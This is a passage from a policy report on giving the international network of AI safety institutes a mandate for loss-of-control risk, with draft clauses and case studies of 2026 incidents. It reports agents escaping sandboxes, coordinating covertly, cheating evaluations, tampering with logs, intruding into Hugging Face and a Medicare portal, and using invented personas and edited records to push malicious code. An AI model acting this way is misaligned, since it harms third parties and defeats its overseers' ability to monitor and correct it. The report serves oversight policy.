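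At least two institutes should also make their estimates independently before the members combine them. Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that too much sharing can produce a research "monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same methods. If all ten institutes used one British test and the strongest models had learned to recognise it, the members would all reach the same wrong estimate.

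#### When the members must act

The mandate also needs triggers for meetings, because a yearly report is no use in the week after an AI system escapes. Without them, the government with most to lose from publicity can always say that the event is not yet serious enough to discuss. Letting any single member call a meeting removes that argument, though members will occasionally spend an hour on a false alarm.

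A public warning should require a request from more than one member, because a mistaken warning could harm a company or set off a panic. The members could also reassess the risk early when a model first passes an agreed test, for instance by copying itself to an outside server and keeping the copy running. The World Internet Conference's researchers similarly recommend setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities before systems go into use.

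Whatever trigger the mandate set, the Network could not act as an emergency service. Gruetzemacher notes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. Such an incident would be over or out of control before officials in Tokyo and Ottawa had joined a call. The call could still help other developers check whether their own agents could use the same route.

### Sharing information and keeping it confidential

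If a mandate for loss of control kept the mission statement's phrase "as appropriate", a member could withhold news of an AI system's escape for months. But developers would stop talking to the institutes if the mandate required members to share everything.

Thurnherr has worked out where the line might run for the British and American institutes. She asks of each kind of information whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or misuse existing ones, and whether the information is sensitive or belongs to a company. She then sorts it into three groups:

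- The institutes should share definitions of incidents, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software and lessons about running an institute by default.
- They should decide case by case on detailed test methods, forecasts, early research and the results of tests on models that are already in use.
- They should keep unreleased models, the results of tests on them and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies out of the Network for now, though they might share some of this with a trusted ally.

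Thurnherr's scheme works well for classifying incidents, since the members can discuss definitions and severity levels openly. It is harder to apply to the incidents themselves. The most useful part of a report on an escaped agent is the route it took, but a thief might be able to use a detailed description of that route to get into the developer's systems. Thurnherr accepts that less detailed reports could go to the Network.

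The members could therefore split the reporting duty in two. All ten would receive a short notice within days, stating what kind of system was involved, what it did, whether anyone had contained it and what other operators should check. The full account would go only to members with secure arrangements for handling it. A Kenyan official would then know enough to warn local companies without receiving anything the developer had a strong reason to protect.

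A member that withheld something would have to say so and give the reason, whether law, a contract or national security. Nobody could check every claim, but a member that cited national security ten times in a year could expect questions.

The mandate needs a separate clause on confidentiality because too little and too much secrecy both do damage. Adan and colleagues expected companies to be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew the results would be passed on. If the rules are vague, officials tend to protect themselves by keeping everything secret. A common solution is to let the member that supplied the information decide who may see it, and to have the restriction lapse after a fixed period unless that member renews it.

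*AI Security Priorities* (2026) raises the related idea of a safe harbour, which protects a company that shares information in good faith from some of the legal consequences. It also suggests tiered access and clear reporting obligations. Only governments can change what a company is liable for, so the Network could not grant a safe harbour, but it could record which members offer one.

Many governments may have little to share at first. The World Internet Conference's researchers reviewed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They relied on public information up to the end of August 2026, so they may have missed confidential arrangements. Still, a duty to pass on incident reports would have no effect in a country where nobody collects them, so a mandate should require each member to name an office to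 collect them.

### Decisions, reports, money and review

CSIS described the Network as deciding by consensus or by members opting in, and warned that consensus can make collective action difficult. Opting in works for a joint test, which three institutes can run without the other seven, but it works badly for classifying an incident. If four members put an event at one level and six at another, a minister needs to know which level is the Network's answer.

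CSIS suggested that members who contribute more should eventually have more say, which would probably favour the United States and the UK. This would be awkward for loss of control, because many incidents would involve companies in those two countries. Adan and colleagues would give votes only to members with established institutes or equivalent bodies. That would leave judgements to people who can interpret the evidence, but it might exclude Kenya from decisions about risks that also affect Kenyans.

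The number of members needed for a decision could depend on what is at stake. One member could call a meeting, seven of the ten could classify an incident or adopt the yearly assessment, and all ten would have to agree to change the mandate. Outvoted members could publish their reasons. A developer's home government could then dispute an incident's classification but could not block it alone.

The mandate would also have to say who receives the reports. CSIS recommended that the institutes keep using the AI summits as a public venue, although it saw the summits moving from safety towards adoption and innovation. Summits attract attention, but their host and agenda change each time, so they are poorly suited to holding the institutes to account. The ministers in charge of the institutes would be better recipients because they have the power to act on the reports. If the mandate also obliged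 them to reply in public, a minister who had read that agents were evading their monitors would have to say what the government intended to do about it, and would then be responsible for the outcome.

A well-written mandate can still fail for lack of money or staff. Members that promised an assessment but set aside no staff would rush to write it in the last two weeks of March. Adan and colleagues suggested voluntary contributions at first and later perhaps a formula based on the size of each economy. They also thought the Network might accept money from companies or charities for particular projects, with strong rules on transparency. Taking company money for this work would be a mistake, because the members would be grading incidents at the same companies. Staff time may be easier to obtain than cash. If each of the ten members gave 60 working days a year, the Network would have 600 days,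 or a little under three full-time posts.

Finally, the members would have to revisit the text, since definitions and access to models change quickly. Thurnherr expected her scheme to need frequent adaptation, and the International AI Safety Report changed its definition of loss of control within a year. But if the mandate expired unless everyone agreed to renew it, any member could end it by doing nothing. It is safer to set a review date and keep the old text in force until the members agree on a new one.

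### Three versions side by side

| Clause | Mission statement of 2024 | Naming mandate | Coordinating mandate | Binding mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks of advanced AI in general | Adds the words "loss of control" | Definition, precursors and severity levels | A definition precise enough for a court |
| Tasks | Research, testing, guidance, inclusion | The same | Yearly assessment, classification of incidents, meetings | Also inspections or checks before release |
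| Triggers | None | None | A fixed date, or any member's request | Thresholds set in law |
| Information | Shared "as appropriate" | The same | Short notices to all, with reasons for withholding | Developers must hand over records |
| Confidentiality | No rule | No rule | The supplying member controls access | Legal protection and penalties |
| Decisions | No rule | No rule | Seven of ten for most matters | Voting rule in a treaty or law |
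| Reports to | Nobody | Nobody | Ministers, who must reply | Governments, and courts in disputes |
| Resources | None | None | Promised staff time | Compulsory contributions |
| Review | None | None | Every two years | Formal amendment |
| Answers for | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Knowing, and coordinating among members | Also using its powers properly |

The members could write a mandate that names loss-of-control risk by adding one phrase to their current plan. They plan to "advance research on risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems", and could add "including the risk of losing control of them".

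Even under a binding mandate, the Network would share responsibility for the outcome with the developers it supervised, much as an aviation regulator is responsible for its inspections and an airline for its flights.

The coordinating mandate lies between them and needs the most drafting. The text below is an illustration and does not come from any government.

> **Illustration of a coordinating mandate**
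>
> 1. "Loss of control" means that the people responsible for operating an AI system cannot reliably direct, modify or stop it. A "precursor" is an attempt by an AI system to avoid monitoring, correction or shutdown without instructions to do so.
> 2. The members publish a joint assessment of the risk of loss of control by 31 March each year. They state how confident they are and what information they requested but did not receive.
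> 3. The members classify precursors and loss-of-control events by level. At level 0, a safeguard stopped the attempt. At level 1, operators regained control within a day. At level 2, they needed longer, or outside help. At level 3, regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.
> 4. A member that learns of an event at level 1 or above sends the others a short notice within three days. If it withholds information, it states whether law, contract or national security is the reason.
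> 5. The member that supplies information decides who may see it.
> 6. Any member may call a meeting, which the coordinator holds within 24 hours.
> 7. Seven members may adopt an assessment, a classification or a public warning. Members that disagree may publish their reasons.
> 8. The members report to their ministers, who reply in public within 90 days.
> 9. Each member names a contact whom the others can reach at any hour and provides 60 working days of staff time a year.
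> 10. The members review this text every two years. It remains in force until all of them agree to change it.
> 11. Developers and governments remain responsible for preventing and ending loss of control.

An agent that engineers needed three days to delete would be a level 2 event under this text, and every member would hear of it within three days of the first institute learning about it. The word "learns" is a weakness, because an institute that never asked its country's developers about incidents would have nothing to report and would break no rule. The members could add a duty to ask each developer once a quarter, which an institute can do even if it has no power to require an answer.

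The text also handles gradual loss of control badly. If officials in a ministry approve an AI system's recommendations for a year without reading them, clause 1 does not apply, because they could still stop the system at any time. The system also has not tried to avoid anything. Widening the definition to include such cases would bring in thousands of offices and require judging how carefully people read, which no test can settle. The members could describe the problem in the yearly assessment, but they would have no incident to classify.

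## What a mandate would have changed in the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test attacked or tried to deceive outside organisations in at least three incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent read non-public files on an Australian government portal. Agents that the UK institute was testing tried to get malicious code into a public software project. What a mandate for loss-of-control risk could have changed in each case depends on who knew about the incident and when.

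### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with some safeguards switched off to measure its models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they broke into Hugging Face because they were trying to solve their evaluation tasks and inferred that the company might have the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

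The first warning signs had appeared two months earlier. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, tightened access and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents found another way onto the internet the next day.

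Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. In early July, its incident response leaders had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to look into what its agents were doing, and on 20 July the two companies found that they held the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

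Three outside investigators then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, agents had developed a general way to cheat on the evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and tried to tamper with logs during that time. OpenAI had defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs of May and June.

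### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. When that failed, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but the portal held no individual patients' data.

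Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. After searching old logs, OpenAI had the breach on record by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody read the email for about 36 hours. Technicians confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

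Australia's AI Safety Institute, the country's member of the Network, heard about the breach on 19 September, after an official in the responsible minister's office asked that afternoon whether anyone had involved the institute. The official suggested doing so early the following week because "we will get asked when they were advised".

By Australian dates, the institute learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, nobody had noticed it. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling the government, and it took another nine days for the news to get from one part of the government to another.

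Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). But the company did have higher-level contacts, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

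### The UK institute's own evaluation

From 25 to 28 July, the UK institute had similar trouble with models from two companies. It was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents practise hacking, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the scope of the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion, took the other two.

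In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, which had been common practice in such tests. The agents had not escaped from their sandboxes. The institute had also not told them to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The institute noted that this did not fully explain the behavior, since agents sometimes acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

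On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Before publishing its report, the institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted the other people affected. It was also working with Anthropic and OpenAI and planned an outside review by METR.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | UK evaluation |
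|---|---|---|---|
| Agents acted against outsiders | 11–13 July | 18 June | 25–28 July |
| Operator noticed | 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August | 28 July |
| Affected organisation knew | By 16 July, through its own work | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | GitHub heard before the institute published |
| A Network member knew | 21 July at the latest | 19 September | 28 July, because a member ran the test |

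### Did the operators lose control?

None of the incidents meets the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control in either wording. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research systems and stop all work with one family of models, which must have been expensive. But within days it had a clear way to regain control and was using it.

The Hugging Face intrusion meets the definition of loss of control in the EU's Code of Practice, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents or shut them out. It closed one route on 5 July, but the agents had found another by 8 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported the model family shut down by 23 July, then found one more copy, which it stopped on 29 July. Nothing suggests that this copy resisted, but OpenAI evidently did not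 know about everything it was running.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, has since offered another definition of loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The word "constrain" covers failures of containment, so the Hugging Face intrusion fits even more easily. The panel was more cautious in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict severe loss of control.

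The Medicare breach is harder to classify. One agent misbehaved for a short time, and OpenAI could presumably have stopped it if anyone had been watching. If every unwanted action showed that the operator could not "direct" the model, the Code's definition would cover all misalignment. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. Together, these incidents are fairly good evidence that it could not direct its agents reliably, even if no single one proves it.

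In the British case, shutdown worked as soon as somebody tried it. The institute's direction of the agents had already failed, though it had never told them to keep away from real people.

| Definition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | UK evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2025 and 2026) | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Arguable | Doubtful |
| UN panel | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
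| Illustrative coordinating mandate | Level 2 | No clear level | Level 1 or 2 |

The last row shows a gap in the illustrative mandate. The Medicare agent broke into someone else's website to answer a question, but it is not known to have tried to avoid monitoring, correction or shutdown, which the definition of a precursor requires. That definition covers only an agent's behaviour towards its operator, so the members would need to add unauthorised actions against third parties.

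The other fault is that the levels depend on how long operators take to regain control, but the text does not say when to start counting. If the count starts at discovery, the UK institute regained control within an hour and the event is at level 1. If it starts with the agents' first unsanctioned action, the institute took about three days and the event is at level 2. The members should count from the first action, because otherwise poor monitoring would lower an event's level.

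#### Accidents or something worse

People also disagree about whether these incidents offer much evidence about loss of control. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that they mainly reflect engineering failures. The UN panel partly agreed, calling neglected cybersecurity the default interpretation of the Hugging Face case. But it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

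OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. In its technical report, the company attributed them to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The combination looks less rare given the UK institute's experience, where hard or apparently impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents also all appeared within two weeks. The Network could record such events without first settling the argument, and a consistent record would probably help to settle it.

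### What the Network did, and what a naming mandate would have added

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, UK AISI published an account of the Network's meeting in Seoul, where members had shown one another evaluation tools and discussed the difficulties of testing agents. A search found no statement by the Network about any of the three incidents. The search could have missed a short notice, and members may have talked privately, but the Network had no procedure that would have prompted a statement.

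A naming mandate would not have provided one, so nobody would have heard about any of the incidents a day sooner.

A mandate might have had a slower effect. If the members had named loss of control in November 2024, by 2026 they might have run a joint test of how agents behave when a task seems impossible, and learned to restrict internet access in such tests. There is some reason to doubt this, because the UK institute had been studying loss of control for over a year and still left internet access open. It later admitted that it had once judged this risk acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

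### The same summer under a coordinating mandate

Under the illustrative coordinating mandate, a member must notify the others within three days of learning about an event. For a binding mandate, suppose that national laws also required whoever runs an AI system to report an event to a member of the Network within three days of noticing it. The dates below are the latest on which the other members would have received a notice.

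| Incident | Naming mandate | Coordinating mandate | Binding mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal compromise, found 5 July | No notice | No notice | 11 July |
| Hugging Face intrusion, linked to OpenAI 20 July | No notice | 24 July | 26 July, or 24 July if the public news counts |
| Medicare portal | No notice | 22 September | 18 August |
| UK evaluation | No notice | 31 July | 31 July |

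#### A meeting on 22 July

In the Hugging Face case, a coordinating mandate would have produced a notice only after the intrusion was public. If the American institute learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, its notice would have been due on 24 July, when officials in every member country could already have read about it. All the delay before the announcement occurred within OpenAI, and an agreement among governments does not oblige a company to tell them anything.

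A meeting could have been more useful than the notice. Any member could have called one on 21 July for the next day. The participants would naturally have asked whether any of them was running cyber tests with similar agents, and the British representative would have had to say that a test with open internet access was planned or under way. The first unsanctioned actions in that test came on 25 July.

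A meeting on 22 July would have given the institute a better chance of avoiding its own incident, but would not have guaranteed it. The institute might have paused the test or assigned someone to watch it. But it evidently did not change its plans in the four days after OpenAI's announcement, which it could have read without a meeting. It might also have checked only OpenAI's models, when nearly all the trouble came from Anthropic's.

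#### Nine days in Canberra

The Australian institute would have had to notify the other members of the Medicare breach by 22 September, three days after it heard. The prime minister revealed the breach later that month, so the other members would have learned of it a few days earlier at most. In that time, they could have asked OpenAI whether its agents had entered their own governments' websites, and checked whether an email from the company had gone unread in a public inbox.

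The mandate could also have shortened the nine days the news spent inside the Australian government. If the members had also given developers their round-the-clock contacts, OpenAI could have called the institute directly on 10 September. Services Australia would still have needed to know, but the institute could have told it that day.

Asking OpenAI might have saved more time. If the institutes had questioned each developer once a quarter, and one round had fallen on 1 September, OpenAI would have had the Medicare breach on record for almost three weeks. It would have had to disclose the breach, refuse to answer or mislead a government. A round on 1 July would have been too early, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach.

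Officials might have resisted telling nine other governments so soon. Services Australia had rated the incident's impact as low, and on 18 September its head of cybersecurity planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent. The illustrative mandate does not list embarrassment as a ground for withholding information, but a government could fairly easily describe an embarrassing breach of its own systems as a national security matter.

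#### The coordinator's own incident

The coordinating mandate would have made the clearest difference in the British case, because the UK institute knew everything from the first hour and no company stood in the way of sharing it. The institute would have had to tell the other nine members by 31 July. Any of them that ran agents with internet access could then have looked for the same faults, including tasks that agents could not solve as intended and monitoring that detected problems only afterwards.

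The institutes would have had a practical reason to hurry. One agent had left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Agents in another institute's tests could conceivably have done the same until GitHub removed the material.

The case is also awkward because the UK would have been reporting on itself to a network it coordinates. Under the illustrative mandate, seven members can classify an event, so the UK could not have decided its own grade. But the other members would have had to rely on the UK's account of the facts unless it let some of them read the transcripts.

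### National laws and a binding mandate

In the Hugging Face case, a legal reporting duty could have applied before the intrusion. On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had gained administrator-level control of one of its internal services. With a three-day deadline, it would have had to report this by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

But OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem, so its report would probably have described the problem as solved. To prevent the intrusion, a regulator would have had to keep the evaluations stopped until OpenAI explained how the agents had come to work together. The regulator would have needed the power to delay tests as well as the right to receive reports, and staff who could see in a day or two what OpenAI's leaders had missed.

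A law with a lower threshold would have required a report of the unauthorised internet access on 26 May, six weeks before the intrusion. It would also have produced many reports of events that had no serious consequences, and a small regulator might not have acted on this one.

Rules on containment would have addressed the danger more directly. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes an October open letter whose signatories want organisations to isolate the most advanced models from external networks at first, under independent oversight, and want an international registry of significant incidents. Their proposal covers model testers as well as developers, so it would have applied to the UK institute, which had deliberately opened its test to the internet. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and failed, so a containment rule would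 have helped there only if somebody outside the company had checked that the isolation worked.

The EU's AI Act does not clearly cover internal prototypes that a developer does not intend to release, such as the OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, nonetheless said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Existing laws can also leave the Network out of incident reporting. Under California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, developers report incidents to the state's emergency services office.

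#### How much earlier Australia would have heard

A duty to report within three days would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach by 15 August, 26 days before it did. The government could have taken the portal offline a month earlier. The duty would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

A binding mandate for developers to monitor their agents in real time might have saved Australia more time than one that only set a deadline for reports. By October, OpenAI was monitoring models during training and had set an alarm for unexpected internet contact. When an agent got into a New South Wales government system, the company told the state within 48 hours. No law required it to, but the prime minister had recently criticised it in public for its late warning about Medicare, which gave it a strong reason to be quick.

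Australia is moving towards such a law. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach and announced a new AI safety regulator. HeadTopics reported that OpenAI had broken no current law and that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Reports differ on how firm the reporting duty is. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying *The Guardian*, says only that the government will consider making notification mandatory.

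An Australian law would also have to apply to a test that an American company ran on its own computers. Australia could pressure OpenAI, which does business there, but it would have less leverage over a foreign developer with no customers or staff in the country.

In the British case, a binding mandate would have added nothing to a coordinating one unless it also covered state bodies. Most proposals for mandatory reporting are about companies, and a law could easily leave out the government's own testers.

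### Noticing loss of control outside tests

All three incidents happened during evaluations, where the operator keeps full records and has reason to expect odd behaviour. Even so, OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach, and the UK institute took three days to notice its own agents' behaviour. In ordinary use, agents work for millions of customers without anyone at the developer watching.

There is reason to expect less trouble in ordinary use. OpenAI found that, in the same hacking evaluation, a model's rate of attempts to compromise the systems around it can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products would also have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. The UK institute saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. But a rate a hundred times lower still produces more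 attempts if people use the model a thousand times as much, and the absence of reports could also mean that few people are looking.

By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, using about 7,000 dedicated processors. The American institute's annual allocation of $10 million would pay for less than three weeks of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. Anthropic said it had gone through hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. The institutes could not repeat searches on this scale, but they could ask how a developer had searched and test the method by planting known cases of misbehaviour in a sample.

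The organisations under attack sometimes notice first, as Hugging Face and Epoch AI did. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 when agents in another company's evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff. Services Australia did not notice the Medicare breach first, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

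Victims and developers usually hold different evidence. Hugging Face could see an attack but had to work out who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' logs but did not know that one of their targets had reported an attack. The two companies connected their cases only when they compared credentials, a week after the intrusion ended. If victims and developers had entered basic details on a shared list, such as the date, the type of target and the accounts involved, the companies might have made the connection within a day or two of Hugging Face's announcement. The Network could run such a list under a coordinating mandate, but it would get developers' details only if companies volunteered them or national law required them.

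Finding out why the agents behaved as they did takes far more access. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigators who could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Within the Network, only the EU's AI Office can demand any access of this kind. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, so there may be no company with logs to search, and the first sign of trouble would probably come from a victim.

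## Who would have to agree, and by what route

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 politicians, company executives and researchers to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Paris Declaration, which several of them signed that day, is probably the closest governments have come to giving the Network a role in dealing with loss of control. Only four of the Network's ten members signed it. More of them would have to agree to a mandate, and the stronger versions would also need agreement from parliaments or leaders from outside the Network.

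### What the signatories committed themselves to

The declaration contains three main commitments and mentions the Network only in the first, where the signatories "are committed to establishing" a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want the framework to focus on dangerous misuse and on the risks of growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". The promise is fairly firm, but it has no date.

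The signatories used weaker verbs for the Network. In the text the Dutch government published, they "recognize the role" that existing networks, including this one, "can play" in making evaluation methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. This wording leaves the Network free to decline the role. The Network already works on making methods comparable, so the signatories gave it no new task. They did not ask it to build the framework or to assess the risk.

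*Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that, according to the French presidency, the common framework would use the Network's work. France may well want that, but the signatories did not put it in writing.

The third commitment covers incidents and does not mention the Network. The signatories saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm, which are the main tasks of a coordinating mandate. On the question of who should carry out these tasks, they went no further than recognising the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They would therefore have to conclude that a mechanism would help and settle its scope before anyone started work.

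Developers also promised to build in ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, where the incidents of 2026 began and where the EU's AI Act is unclear. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. Somebody will have to design the format and maintain the repository. If the Network did this, it could get more regular work on loss of control than the recognition of its "role" would bring it.

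The declaration is not binding, and according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators and people to follow them up. A coordinating mandate would supply some of those people, but not the regulators.

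#### Who signed

Published lists of the signatories differ. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch government's list of 10 November also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but only nine companies. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) reported that the Canadian prime minister's list included the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society groups. Sakana AI is not on the Dutch list. The declaration remains open to new signatures. A search found no later signatories but may have missed some.

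Going by the longer list of countries, Network members Canada, France, Japan and the UK signed, while Australia, the European Union, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United States did not. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion but did not sign. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that the list of participants included no official EU representative. Google and Meta did not sign either.

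Presidents and prime ministers signed for the four, and they have more authority than the institute directors who launched the Network. If the head of the Japanese institute wanted loss of control on the agenda of the next meeting, she could now cite her own prime minister's signature under those words, while a director in Singapore or Kenya has no similar signature to cite.

### Where the members stand

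A search found no member government that has publicly proposed making the Network responsible for loss of control. Members' views have to be inferred from their general statements on international AI governance, and for some members there is very little evidence.

#### The United States

The American government has rejected global regulation of AI several times. On 1 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official had said Washington would press the other G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Three weeks later, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in his speech at the UN (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

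These statements do not rule out everything the Network might do. The Network already exists and oversees nobody, and the United States claims credit for founding it. A naming mandate would not change that. A coordinating mandate is a less clear case, because an American official could plausibly describe a body that grades incidents at American companies as an oversight body, even if it could not give those companies orders. A binding mandate is plainly what Trump was objecting to.

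#### The dispute over access to models

The same month, Washington also interfered with the UK institute's testing. *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes a British government statement confirming that the institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Politico then reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute unless American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose report of 25 September appeared in Business Standard. The administration wanted to ensure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners.

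The request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. In *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), published by The Straits Times, Reuters interpreted the reversal as a softening of the American stance on international safety work, but it had not yet received comment from Trump's representatives or the two companies.

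The administration interrupted the testing with a request rather than a law, and at least one company complied. The UK and the United States both belonged to the Network, but this did not prevent the interruption. The American objection was about security, not about what the British were testing for. An institute that could show it stored unreleased models safely could answer that objection, whether it wanted to study bioweapons or agents that evade their monitors.

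#### The United Kingdom

The British government has become much keener on international agreements. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement from an earlier AI summit in Paris. According to DW, a spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided some harder questions about national security. The Paris text of November 2026 is hardly clearer about who will do what, but this time the UK signed without the United States.

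Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, wants to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to agree on what he calls a single set of global principles and standards. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was nearing a tipping point. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes his proposed "Manchester Compact", under which leaders would agree to keep humans in control of AI systems, require developers to report risks and incidents, let independent experts assess companies, and direct the technology toward public benefit.

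Prime Minister Burnham relied on a letter to him from the UK institute, which coordinates the Network. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

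Reports of Burnham's plans do not mention the Network, however. He has offered the UK institute's expertise to evaluate companies' models, and the institute is expected to publish proposed international technical standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. British ministers may prefer their own institute's standards to a text that ten bodies have negotiated line by line. But they also have a reason to work through the Network, because eight of its members belong to the G20, and a standard that all eight had already adopted would be easier to defend in Manchester than one written by the UK institute alone.

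#### The European Union and the other members

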